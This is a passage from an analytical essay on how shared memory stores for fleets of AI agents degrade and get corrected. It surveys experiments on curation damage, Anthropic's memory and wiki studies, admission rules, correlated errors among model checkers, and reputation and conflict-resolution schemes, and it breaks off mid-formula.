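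A company can make some of these entries easier to maintain by recording who made a judgment and when. "In March, the purchasing manager said that late deliveries were the reason" remains true whatever happens to the supplier. The agent reading it must still judge whether the reason applies today, but an old judgment is no longer written as a current fact. An official record of decisions also helps. In the archive used in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, an agent that asks about a memory gets back the original record and, if there is one, the record that replaced it. The agent can then check a decision as easily as a line of code, provided that somebody records each change of mind.

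How much checking an entry needs also depends on what an agent will use it for. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) gives the example of a stored delivery address that an agent could use for routine printed documents or for a high-value item, where a mistake would be much more serious. When no curator can verify an entry, an operator could let agents act on it if a mistake would be easy to undo, and require a person's approval before a large payment or a deletion. This limits the harm from such entries but takes some human attention.

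The evidence therefore favors the engineering view for entries whose source agents can reread, and this doesn't depend on models getting smarter. For preferences, reasons and other claims without such a source, better reasoning helps only if the change left some trace. How much this limits a fleet depends on its work. A coding fleet's store may hold mostly facts about files its agents can open, while a sales team's may hold mostly what customers want and why earlier deals failed.

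## Whether repeated curation damages the store, and whether stronger models do it better

To fix a bad entry, a curator has to change the store, and every change could introduce a new mistake. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues measured this damage separately from other kinds of memory decay. The tasks never changed, so no entry could go stale, and the model was given correct solutions to learn from, so no false observation could get into the store. Any harm had to come from how the model turned good evidence into lessons.

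### Failing puzzles it had already solved

The clearest test uses ARC-AGI puzzles. The solver looks at a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. The researchers took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. They showed the model the puzzles again one at a time, each with its correct solution, and had it update a set of general lessons after each one. After ten rounds of this, the model used its lessons to try the same puzzles and solved 52.6% of them, or 10 out of 19. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, which conflicts with the detailed results.)

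When the model instead wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions in a single update, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the memory. The same model, given the same evidence, did a lot of harm when it worked through the solutions one by one.

A fall from a perfect score can be partly an effect of selection. If researchers pick puzzles because a model has just solved them, it may miss some on the next attempt even without memory. Zhang and colleagues also ran the whole experiment ten times on a larger set of 33 puzzles that the model could solve without memory:

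| Memory | Average share solved in one run | Solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After one round of updates | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After ten rounds of updates | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

Results varied by about five percentage points from run to run, so the small drop in the average after one round may be noise. The drop after ten rounds is much larger. Selection can't explain the fall from 55.1% to 38.5%, because the model had memory in both cases.

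The last column shows a different kind of loss. Without memory, the model had some chance of solving any of the puzzles. After one round, it solved 22 of them about 83% of the time on average and never solved the other 11. The lessons had made both its successes and its failures more consistent. This could hurt a fleet whose operator gives several instances the same hard problem and keeps whichever answer works, because lessons in memory may lead every instance to the same wrong approach.

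The decline also appeared in other settings. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of simple science experiments, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then fell until the test ended at 100, in some cases to below the no-memory baseline. In WebShop, a simulated online store, agents using one published memory method succeeded 64% of the time with lessons from 8 past episodes, but 20% of the time with lessons from 128, no better than with no memory. In ALFWorld, where agents do household tasks described in text, agents scored 17 to 38 points lower with lessons that a model updated batch by batch than with lessons it wrote in one pass.

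Long prompts don't seem to be the cause. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by fewer than four points. A program that searches for better instructions recovered part of the loss, but it did so by instructing the solver to distrust the memory.

### Which part of an update does the damage

To find out what goes wrong in an update, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order and restricted what it could see or do when it updated its lessons. The table shows accuracy after 400 updates.

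| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons while seeing the old ones | 50.0% |
| Add or delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw episodes and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Letting the model delete lessons but not rewrite them raised accuracy by 20.8 points. Among the versions that could only add lessons, hiding the old ones from the model raised accuracy by 20 points. An early mistake apparently does harm even if it is never edited, because the model reads it and writes the next lesson to match. The paper calls rewriting the most damaging step, but by these figures seeing old lessons did almost as much harm. Even the best version with lessons scored 6.6 points below the raw episodes, so the model lost some useful detail when it first summarized them.

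A model that could add and delete entries scored 14 points higher than one that could only add them, which is encouraging for curator agents. Revoking an entry removes it without rewording it, so it should avoid much of the damage from rewriting. Hiding old lessons from a curator is harder, since it can't correct an entry it hasn't read. An operator could have one agent write a lesson from the raw episodes alone and another compare it with what the store already contains.

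*Use and Disuse* (2026) proposes instructions that limit the damage in a different way. Each time the model condenses its memory, it describes what it did in less detail, but it must carry every lesson forward without shortening it. It can merge identical lessons or revise one in light of a later statement. This should keep a lesson's conditions from disappearing over many rewrites, but it wouldn't restore a condition that the model left out at the start. And because an accepted lesson "is not judged again", a mistaken one stays until later evidence contradicts it.

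### How good evidence becomes a bad lesson

Zhang and colleagues identify three mechanisms. One is *wrong grouping*, in which the model draws a general lesson from episodes that don't belong together. The experiment used puzzles from six families and gave the model eight new examples at each step. When the model could keep raw examples and choose when to summarize, it eventually kept some from all six families, but this took 71 steps and 568 examples. When it had to write lessons at every step, it often merged examples from different families. So the model could learn to tell the families apart, but it had to write these lessons before it had seen enough examples.

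The retailer's curator could make the same mistake in the first week. If it saw prices in cents in both the products and orders tables, it might write one rule for all prices. The rule would work until the company changed only one of the tables.

Memory also degrades when lessons lose their conditions, as happened with the retailer's discount rule. Some ALFWorld tasks require an agent to put an object somewhere, and others require it to clean the object first. Lessons that had lost their conditions looked relevant to both kinds of task and misled the agent. The researchers also ran a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks and compared lessons drawn only from the current task with a cumulative memory drawn from all the tasks so far. A language model labeled the entries, and it classed them as overgeneral about five times as often in the cumulative memory and as useless about twenty times as often.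 Both gaps widened as the sequence went on.

The remaining mechanism is *overfitting*, where a lesson fits the particular examples too closely. When the researchers kept giving the model puzzles from a single family, it still solved those exact puzzles but failed on simple variations of them. An operator could easily miss this, because a fleet that does the same kind of work every week would keep doing well until a slightly different job came in.

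A single bad lesson can measurably reduce an agent's success. In WebShop, one stored procedure led the agent to keep clicking through pages of results when it should have bought something. Success rose after the researchers removed only that entry. A curator could find such a lesson by testing the agent with each entry removed in turn, even without understanding why the lesson was wrong, but this would take many runs if the store were large.

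### Whether stronger models avoid the decline

In the experiments described so far, the researchers decided when and how the model updated its memory. A capable model might do better if it could manage the memory itself. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running four models, each at its highest reasoning setting, in a coding agent called OpenCode. The agents could inspect, revise and delete anything in their memory.

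| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps | Drop from best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% | 10 points |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% | 22 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% | 22 points |

All four models improved and then declined. The two that were initially better at the puzzles lost about half as many points as the other two, which suggests that stronger models do less damage. But GPT-5.5 ended ten points below its no-memory baseline, the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5.5 was already good at the puzzles, so memory could lower its score much more than raise it. Only Claude Sonnet 5 ended above its baseline, keeping 8 of the 18 points it had gained. (The paper's caption says every model fell to or below its baseline, which is wrong for Sonnet 5.) So the best puzzle solver did not get the most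 lasting benefit from its memory.

These scores are probably quite noisy. They are all multiples of two points, as they would be if each model were tested on the 50 puzzles used elsewhere in the paper. If each score comes from one attempt at 50 puzzles, the standard error of a score near 70% is six or seven points, and GPT-5.5's initial gain is just one more puzzle solved. Measuring the drop from the best score in a series also exaggerates it, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. The 22-point drops are harder to explain by chance than the drops of 10 and 12 points.

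The researchers also tested a switch to a weaker curator. GPT-5.4 wrote the first lessons for ALFWorld, and the much smaller GPT-5-nano then kept updating them from the same episodes. Performance fell for all three models that used the lessons. An operator who gives curation to a cheap model could lose good lessons this way. But a weaker curator may be only part of the problem, since GPT-5.4 damaged its own lessons in the puzzle test.

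The best evidence of improvement between model generations comes from Anthropic, whose study of agent memory includes models newer than any of these four. In one database task, Claude answers a series of questions, each in a new session. After each answer, it sees the correct one and can write notes, which are all that carries over to later sessions.

According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, the notes changed between model generations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses. Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one reference document and began marking which facts it had checked. Sonnet 5 labeled answers as confirmed once the grader had accepted them, and added a correction when it was wrong. Most of Opus 5's entries contained a rule, how the model knew it was right, and warnings about traps it had met. The newer models were therefore recording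 the provenance that a later curator needs.

박정환's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that memory raised the average scores of the newest models, from 0.655 to 0.838 for Opus 5.5 and from 0.644 to 0.833 for Sonnet 5.5. The older Opus 5 rose from 0.564 to about 0.82. The newest models gained less from memory (about 0.18 and 0.19, compared with 0.26), mainly because they scored higher without it. The quality of their notes may have stopped improving, or the task may leave little room for better ones.

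Newer models also need less guidance. Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering in less than half of cases, and an instruction to read them first and test its guesses nearly doubled its score. Sonnet 5 read them first about nine times in ten without prompting. Bad guidance hurt Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, which lost most of their gains from memory when Anthropic told them to record only failures.

The Pokémon Red experiment shows how keeping poor notes can draw a model's effort away from its task. The older model, Sonnet 3.7, made a file for every battle, item and character it met, and spent more and more of its effort maintaining the files. At around 10,000 steps it started its fourth "main" memory folder. Over the next 17 steps it created six files, deleted nine, and didn't move in the game. Claude Fable 5 left out anything the screen already showed, such as its money and position. Opus 5.5 took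 a similar approach and finished the game.

Even the stronger model's notes may contain a mistaken entry. After failing seven times to catch an easy Pokémon, Fable 5 paused between button presses and succeeded on the eighth attempt. It then recorded a rule to change the timing after three failures. Catching a Pokémon in this game depends partly on chance, so the eighth attempt may have been lucky. 机器之心 presents the note as useful, and the note does include the model's evidence. But the rule seems to generalize from one success, and nothing in the account suggests that the model tested it again.

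### Checking notes against the record

A stronger model writing notes in the middle of a task still has to guess what will matter. Anthropic's background review process, dreaming, lets it judge again with the full record of what happened. The location error in the Pokémon experiment shows how this can help. Claude had to cross a mountain from west to east, and a one-way drop near the western entrance would send it back the way it had come. It had wrongly noted that a building it used as a landmark was on the eastern side, so when it left the building, it believed it had already crossed.

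Using the wrong note, Claude fell back three times, decided to give up, and never reached the next city. After a dream corrected the note, a new attempt went back to the mountain and reached the city. 机器之心 describes one attempt with each version of the notes, so the example shows that a review can repair a note, but not how often it will. This mistake could also be found from the log. If Claude had never seen the building and the mountain in the same session, the review might have had nothing to compare.

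A larger test used about 350,000 internal files from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought. In up to 128 sessions, Opus 5 agents built a wiki, a set of linked pages that summarize what the files contain. Each session carried on from the last one. The agents added pages, merged duplicates and checked claims against the original files. Anthropic then graded answers to 25 questions by how many of the required points they included:

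| What the agent could use | Share of required points |
|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search of the original files | 53% |
| Search and wiki together | 61% |

In this case, repeated curation made the store more useful, with results rising from 13% to 48%. But using the wiki alone was still worse than searching the original files. The wiki worked best as a guide to those files, and agents that had both used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question than agents that only searched the files.

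Building the wiki also takes computing, as 박정환 points out, which offsets those savings. If each of the 128 sessions used a million tokens, the wiki would have to answer 6,400 questions before it saved as many tokens as it took to build, though better answers might justify building it much earlier. If the files kept changing, the company would also have to pay to keep the wiki up to date.

The wiki helped most when an answer depended on several documents. On 24 questions about a company merger, more than half of which required combining files, agents using the wiki scored 87%, compared with 73% for agents that only searched. The wiki made no clear difference on another legal task, where each required fact could usually be found in a single file. In one case, Claude turned ten documents totaling 115 kilobytes into a 68-page wiki of 203 kilobytes. The wiki preserved plenty of detail, but it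 was 1.77 times as long as its sources, so it didn't reduce the amount of reading.

Summarizing also caused a loss like the one Zhang and colleagues described. For a task about a company's contracts, several agents wrote to one shared table of contract terms. They overwrote each other's work and left terms out, and a report based on the wiki covered only 41 of 57 required facts. Anthropic had Claude study the failures and rewrite the instructions for building the wiki. Under the new instructions, one agent wrote a separate page for each contract and quoted its terms word for word, and coverage rose. So the improvement came from moving closer to the raw text, as in the puzzle experiments.

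### Whether the two sets of results conflict

In the puzzle experiments, the store got worse as a model updated it, while the wiki got better. The most important difference is probably access to the original evidence. In the streaming tests by Zhang and colleagues, the model had its newest examples and its existing lessons, but no longer had the older examples behind those lessons. If it had misunderstood an older example, the mistake carried over into later updates. The agents that built the wiki could go back to the files at any time. This fits the finding that a model does no damage when it writes its lessons from all the evidence together. It also means that the size of a review matters, because a dream that reads 100 sessions together is closer to the harmless one-pass update than a curator that edits the store after every task is.

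Access to evidence may not explain everything, because the four models in OpenCode had full control over their memory and still declined. If they were free to keep the original examples, the problem would be their choices, and better judgment might be enough to fix it. The experiments with GPT-5.4 somewhat support this, because that model kept raw examples when it was explicitly given the option.

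The tasks also differ in how much generalization they need. A note about where a building is, or which clause a contract contains, needs very little, while a lesson about how to solve a family of puzzles needs a lot and can easily be applied to the wrong family. The retailer's "prices are in dollars" is closer to the first kind, and "discounts apply before tax" to the second. A fleet's store could therefore become a better record of facts about the fleet's surroundings while its general advice gets worse, and an average score for the whole store could hide this.

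The length of the tests is harder to compare. Zhang and colleagues followed their puzzle memories for 400 steps and found peaks well before the end. The Pokémon runs lasted about 10,000 steps, but those steps were game moves, not updates to the notes. The wiki went through 128 sessions, but it covered more of a huge collection of files as it grew, so new pages could have raised the overall score while errors built up on older ones. A better test would keep running sessions on a small, fixed set of files long after the wiki had covered them all, to check whether the answers got worse.

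Anthropic was testing its own models and a feature it sells, and its product page *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* promotes its latest models as "more discerning about what to remember". But Anthropic also reported on the wiki that made no difference and the one that grew larger than its sources, which gives its account some credibility. Zhang and colleagues had less reason to favor any model, since they work mostly at universities and tested models from several companies.

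Claude Sonnet 5 appears in both studies, and the results agree fairly well. In Anthropic's test, it recorded which answers the grader had confirmed. In the puzzle test, it was the only model that still benefited from memory after 400 steps, although its score had fallen ten points from its peak. Newer models gain from memory in Anthropic's results, but the published averages don't show whether those gains shrink over a long run. There is good evidence that stronger models write better notes, but only weak evidence that they stop damaging them over time.

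### What raw episodes can and can't replace

If rewriting loses information, an operator could keep the original episodes and let agents read those. This worked well in ALFWorld, where GPT-5.4-mini completed 54% of tasks with no memory and 90% with all the past episodes in its prompt. Three methods that turned the agent's experience into lessons reached 58%, 65% and 79%. Lessons sometimes did better than raw episodes in other tests. In AppWorld, where agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with one kind of lesson and at most 70% with episodes. In the database test by Suresh and colleagues, ordinary curation also scored higher than a prompt containing every earlier transcript, although the error ranges overlapped.

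A memory store can hold raw episodes without keeping all of them. Zhang and colleagues gave their models room for 50 or 100 puzzle examples and let them decide what to keep, delete or turn into lessons. The models filled the space with examples and wrote few lessons. They were about twice as accurate as models that had to write lessons at every step, and did equally well when they couldn't write lessons at all. But the puzzles came from only six families, so 50 examples left room for eight from each. A retailer's agents might meet thousands of different situations, too many for a small selection to cover.

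Keeping the episodes lets a curator replace a bad summary, but agents soon can't read them all. If an average session runs to 20,000 tokens, a million-token prompt holds 50 sessions. A fleet completing 1,000 sessions a day would fill it in a little over an hour. After that, agents must search their history and may miss what they need. Lorica describes an agent framework that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle in a benchmark called Continual-ARC. The framework picked six memory entries before it saw each new task, and they included the right rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions when they could have. Choosing entries after reading the task would probably help, but search gets harder when thousands of past sessions look alike.

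An accurate record can also mislead. The record of the March session in which an agent found prices in cents will always be accurate about March. But an agent that finds it in July, without the record of the migration, could take it as a description of the current database. The append-only memory tested by Zhou and colleagues did worse than no memory at all for this reason. Somebody still has to link old episodes to later changes, which is curation even if the original records stay unchanged.

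Raw episodes are also awkward to use for lessons that depend on many cases. To learn that vouchers are deducted after tax but seasonal discounts before it, an agent might have to find and compare dozens of orders each time the question came up. A short rule saves that work, so Zhang and colleagues recommend writing summaries selectively and keeping the episodes they came from.

Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, already layers its memory in a similar way. At the start of a session, it loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file, which is an index to more detailed notes. A curator can shorten the index without losing information by moving details into other files and linking to them. The index needs the most careful checking, because a mistake there is loaded into every session.

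This arrangement works only while the original records exist. A company may have to delete old transcripts because they contain customers' personal data or because its contracts limit how long it can keep them. The lessons drawn from those transcripts could stay in the store, but a curator could no longer check them against the original records.

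## Whether many coordinated agents correct errors faster than they spread them

If prices switch from cents to dollars, an outdated note that they are in cents can mislead every agent that relies on a shared store, whereas a private note can mislead only the agent that keeps it. But the first agent to discover the change can also correct all the others with a single shared entry. The outcome depends on how many agents act on the bad entry before one of them notices.

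Suppose each agent that uses the cents entry has a 5% chance of noticing that it is wrong and correcting it. On average, 19 agents will act on the entry before one corrects it, however large the fleet is. A fleet that uses the entry ten times a day will take about two days to correct it, and one that uses it 1,000 times a day will take about half an hour. If 100 agents had each written the same mistake in private notes, each would have to find it separately, and together they would act on it about 1,900 times.

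This calculation makes pooling look very good, but it assumes that agents misled by an entry don't write further bad entries and that corrections take effect at once. It also assumes that each agent has an independent chance of noticing the mistake, which is the most doubtful assumption because copies of one model tend to miss the same things.

### How stored errors reproduce

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that answered questions about hospital records, planned a car's path, or identified attacks on a network. Each agent had its own memory. After each task, the system could store the task and the agent's output as a case, and on later tasks it retrieved the most similar cases as examples. Most tests used GPT-4o-mini. The table shows success rates under four rules for adding cases.

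| What the system added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing after the initial examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every case | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Cases that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Cases that matched the known right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, whether or not that output was right. The new output then went into memory as another example. To measure this effect in the driving task, the researchers replaced the outputs in the retrieved examples with correct ones. The agent did better than one with uncorrected examples, and the gap kept growing when the memory admitted everything or only what a language model approved. With the strictest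 rule, the gap closed after about 2,000 tasks.

Deleting cases helped only if the system could judge their results well. Xiong and colleagues removed cases that agents had used several times with poor results. When the system judged results against the right answers, the deletions raised success from 38.9% to 42.7% on hospital records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When a language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the results, success on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. A large fleet would collect the evidence for such deletions sooner, because its agents would use each case more often. But most fleets would have to rely on a model's judgment. Current models are probably better judges than GPT-4o-mini, but their mistakes would still affect which cases the store keeps.

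### What to let into a shared store

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, tested teams of six agents that wrote to one store over six rounds. Another agent then answered questions using only the store. If the store contained a false claim and nothing against it, that agent repeated the claim 97% to 99% of the time, even when the model was Claude Opus 5. The agent had no other source to check, so the result mainly shows how much its answers depend on what gets into the store.

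Counting votes was a poor way to filter out false claims, because an agent that reads a claim and restates it seems to add support although it has no new evidence. With one model, a majority rule admitted every false claim. Rules that tried to count only independent sources admitted just 5% to 13% of true claims, because true claims get repeated too, and still admitted 12% to 31% of false ones.

The best rule admitted a claim only if it came with new support from a source marked as authoritative and nothing contradicted it. False answers fell to 6% to 9%, compared with 22% to 47% under the other rules that still let the agent answer most questions. But this rule depends on the mark being correct. None of the practical rules consistently kept out false claims across exact copies, reworded copies, and reworded copies marked as authoritative. The retailer's provenance records should therefore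 include which entries an agent had read before it wrote a new one, so that a curator can tell a second observation from a repeat of an earlier entry.

Filtering can also make a store more useful without checking whether its entries are true. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ShareMem, a system for organizations where each employee has a personal agent. Each agent condenses its experience into its own memory, and a second step merges the resulting changes into a shared pool. On coding tasks with one model, agents scored an average of 69.3 out of 100 with this two-stage process, 65.6 when raw sessions went straight to the shared pool's manager, and 65.7 when the pool only added entries and never revised them. On one of the three sets of tasks, however, the two-stage process beat sending raw sessions straight to the manager by only 0.2 points.

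The add-only pools had more than 460 entries each, but an agent could retrieve only five at a time, so near-duplicates may have crowded out better advice. In a separate test on web tasks, the researchers replaced human demonstrations with the agents' own, less reliable attempts. Success fell by 5.9 points with sharing and by 1.5 points without it. The shared pool usually had examples from the website the agent was using, while the private memories had none, so bad examples in the pool were more relevant and probably did more harm. The test therefore doesn't show that private memory resists errors better.

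Sharing helped because it gave agents experience they lacked. It raised success by 4.1 points when agents had no experience of their own with a website, by 1.3 points when they had it for about half of the tasks, and not at all when they had it for nearly all of them. A very strict filter on what agents store can leave them without enough experience to draw on. Agents that started with empty private memories did about 2.6 points worse when they stored only almost perfect attempts than when they stored any attempt that got at least half its steps right.

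### How quickly a correction takes effect

Margalit and colleagues measured how quickly MemClaw corrects facts. This was a vendor testing its own service, although the researchers published their logs and reported several faults. They wrote pairs of contradictory facts, such as two different regions for the same server. In all 90 cases where both facts were stored, the newer one replaced the older one within about six seconds. In a separate test of eight new facts, other agents could typically find each one in 0.8 seconds, and always within two.

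These delays hardly matter for the retailer. Even if its fleet uses an entry 1,000 times a day, on average less than one use falls within a six-second delay. A larger problem was that many corrections were never stored. The service replaced the older fact in only 98 of all 200 cases, mainly because its near-duplicate filter rejected 206 of the 400 writes. Some of these rejections came from the test's repetitive wording. But if a real store lost half of its corrections, the average number of agents that act on the cents entry would rise from 19 to 39.

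The test also measured whether the newer fact replaced the older one, regardless of which was true, so the retailer's mistaken note from the old backup could replace the correct entry as quickly as a true correction could replace an error.

Agents can correct an error only after one of them notices it, and they may not use the evidence that would reveal it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which several agents work on one task. In 90% of these runs, the agents had evidence that contradicted the error but didn't use it. In 41%, the system detected a problem, often because its log showed the agents repeating themselves, but didn't respond effectively. Because the study looked only at failures, it can't show how often agents notice an error and recover.

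### Ten checkers with one blind spot

Suppose a checker has a 20% chance of missing a false entry. If ten checkers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If they are copies of one model and all miss the same entries, the chance is still 20%. The retailer's rule that discounts always apply before tax could be an entry they all miss, because many stores work that way and every copy may find it plausible.

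Most checkers fall between these extremes. For two of them, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the checkers' individual chances of accepting it, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 20% of false claims, both accept the same one 4% of the time when ρ is 0, 12% when it is 0.5, and 20% when it is 1.

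The most direct measurement of copies comes from Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They had 28 models judge factual claims, solutions to math problems, computer programs, and common misconceptions. When they gave the same model the same case several times, with some randomness in its answers, the median correlation between its errors was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. Letting three such answers vote made almost no difference. (These correlations describe an underlying tendency to err, which is not the same quantity as ρ in the formula above.)

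Li and Hai also calculate how often the majority of an unlimited panel would be wrong:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√r)

where p is the accuracy of one member, r is the correlation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each member is right 80% of the time and r is 0.84, even an unlimited number of voters would be wrong 18% of the time, barely better than one voter alone. With r at 0.6, about the average between open models from different families, they would be wrong 14% of the time.

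Using different models helps somewhat, but much less than the number of models suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven developers gave only as much information as 2.2 independent votes, while human annotators scored 5.8 on the same measure. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The questions asked how one sentence relates to another, and the right answer was whatever most of 100 people chose, so the figures may differ for facts about a database. Gorbett and colleagues found that, with one method, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, this rate was slightly higher for mixed pairs.

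Voting can also reject a correct answer that one of the models gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), one model's score on a test of checking mathematical reasoning fell from 76% to 32% when its final answer was chosen by a vote over repeated answers. According to the paper, voting can correct occasional slips, but it reinforces a wrong rule that a model applies consistently.

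Better models may not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. This gives some support to the view that memory decay is a lasting limit, because the errors that remain as models improve may be the ones that other models can't catch. But better models should also make fewer errors. If better training cuts each checker's error rate from 20% to 10% and raises ρ from 0.3 to 0.5, then by the formula for two checkers, the rate at which both accept a false claim still falls from 8.8% to 5.5%.

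Copies can also look at different evidence, even if they reason alike. Suppose 5% of the retailer's orders use a voucher, and each copy tests the discount rule on 20 orders. If all ten copies look at the same 20, there is a 36% chance that none of them sees a voucher. If each picks its own 20 at random, the chance is about one in 28,000. The copies still have to recognize the exception when they see it. Yamanaka, Miyashita and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* that agents should pool their raw experiences and look for statistical patterns across them instead of following the single most similar case. They work for Kioxia, which sells storage, but the argument is sound whenever the same action can have different results.

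An operator can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately about two claims, exactly one of which had to be true. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. In models' written answers, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted, depending on the test. It can't catch an error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, as two copies might with the discount rule.

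Checkers should also reach their own conclusions before they see anyone else's. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) reports that nearly all the agents tested were prone to adopting a group's false memory of a fact they could have checked.

### Giving some writers more weight

Another proposal is to weigh information by its source's record. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, describe Cairn, a service where agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they use. It doesn't rate memory entries, but an operator could apply the same method to the agents that write them. Cairn calculates a score as

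cμ + (1 − c)/2, with c = n/(n + 3)

where μ is roughly the average rating, n is the amount of recent evidence, and c is the confidence in it. Evidence loses half its weight every three days. A tool with no ratings scores 0.5, and one rating of zero lowers that only to 0.458, so a single hostile or mistaken review does little damage.

In simulations, the scores almost perfectly identified agents that always gave wrong answers, provided other agents kept using those agents at least occasionally. When agents refused to use anyone with a low score, detection nearly stopped because nobody collected new evidence about the suspects. The system also failed abruptly once agents that gave everyone else the lowest rating made up about half the population. One company could reach that share cheaply by running copies of a dishonest rater.

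Reputation is less informative inside a fleet that uses one model, because every writer has similar strengths. The operator could instead keep separate scores for different kinds of work, or for the sources that agents cite. Differences between writers matter more in a mixed population. In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, Kim, He and colleagues (2026) had more than 30 different agents contribute successful attempts at household and web tasks to one pool. The program that ranks these attempts can consider which agent made each one and how well that agent does on standard tests. Agents that used the pool completed more tasks in fewer steps, without coordination.

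No reputation system would have caught the retailer's cents entry, though, because the instance that wrote it was right at the time.

### When teams, models or owners differ

So far, the fleet has had one operator who can decide which entry to keep. But suppose the retailer's finance team records that revenue excludes refunds, while the sales team records that it includes them. Each team's agents may be right about their own reports. A vote would favor the larger team, and a rule that keeps the newest entry would favor whichever team wrote last.

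Agents can also misapply a memory entry that is true for someone else. In one version of the tests by Hu, Zhao and colleagues, agents could see other users' preferences. These were labeled with their source, and the agents were told not to treat them as the current user's, but some applied them anyway. On the coding tasks, all four models scored lower with this access than with ShareMem, which shares general lessons but keeps preferences private.

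Leaving each agent to settle conflicts for itself gives inconsistent results. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents a user's stored wishes and a conflicting procedure from a developer. The agents followed the procedure 28% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of conflict. If the finance and sales teams use different models, their agents could read the same two entries and act in opposite ways.

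Several recent designs resolve conflicts between entries within the shared memory itself. In *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026) use fixed rules to compare the evidence for each entry, so the same conflict always has the same outcome. They also keep the disputed information. *LatticeMind* (2026) uses rules for simple conflicts and a language model for the rest. *MELD* (2026), by Lovén, Sauvola and colleagues, instead merges separate memories and preserves contradictions for someone to settle later.

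These designs make decisions consistent and visible, but someone still has to choose the rules. Within one company, a manager can let the database team make the final decision on the price column. A retailer and its supplier would have to negotiate who decides on delivery dates, and either might benefit from keeping an outdated entry. Fast correction is therefore more plausible for a fleet with one owner than for agents from many companies.

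Agents may agree without anyone in charge, but agreement can be slow and need not depend on evidence. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simple game in *Who Is the Influencer?*. Each agent remembers the last 20 labels it has heard, which are meaningless strings of letters. At each step, one random agent says a label and another adds it to its memory. This repeats until the whole group uses the same label.

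The number of interactions needed grew as the size of the group to the power of about 1.3 to 1.4. Going from 3 agents to 24 required 14 to 19 times as many interactions, but these were spread over more agents, so each had to speak only about twice as often. The number also grew as the length of memory to the power of 0.6 to 0.9, so doubling the memory meant about 1.5 to 1.9 times as many interactions. A longer memory takes longer to overwrite because each new label replaces only one old one.

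A shared store with an accepted curator avoids most of this delay, since one correction can replace an entry for everyone. If the retailer's teams instead kept separate stores and passed corrections along in conversation, "prices are in dollars" would have to replace many old mentions of cents, one agent at a time.

The game had no right answer, but in all seven model families that Minegishi and colleagues tested, the group usually settled on the label that its strongest model started with. When they paired a larger model with a smaller one, the larger model's label won 67% to 83% of the time. When they mixed three models of similar size from different families, none had a clear advantage. On real questions, stronger models may deserve more influence because they are right more often, but the game can't test that. If the retailer's strongest model is working from the old backup, the operator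 needs a rule that lets a smaller model overrule it when the smaller model has just queried the price column.

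## Whether upkeep grows faster than the value of what is stored

Correcting errors takes work even when a fleet does it quickly, and a larger store has more entries that can go wrong. A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how that work grows.

Suppose N agents each add a useful entries a day, and a fraction δ of the valid entries expires each day. The number of valid entries, V, then changes each day by

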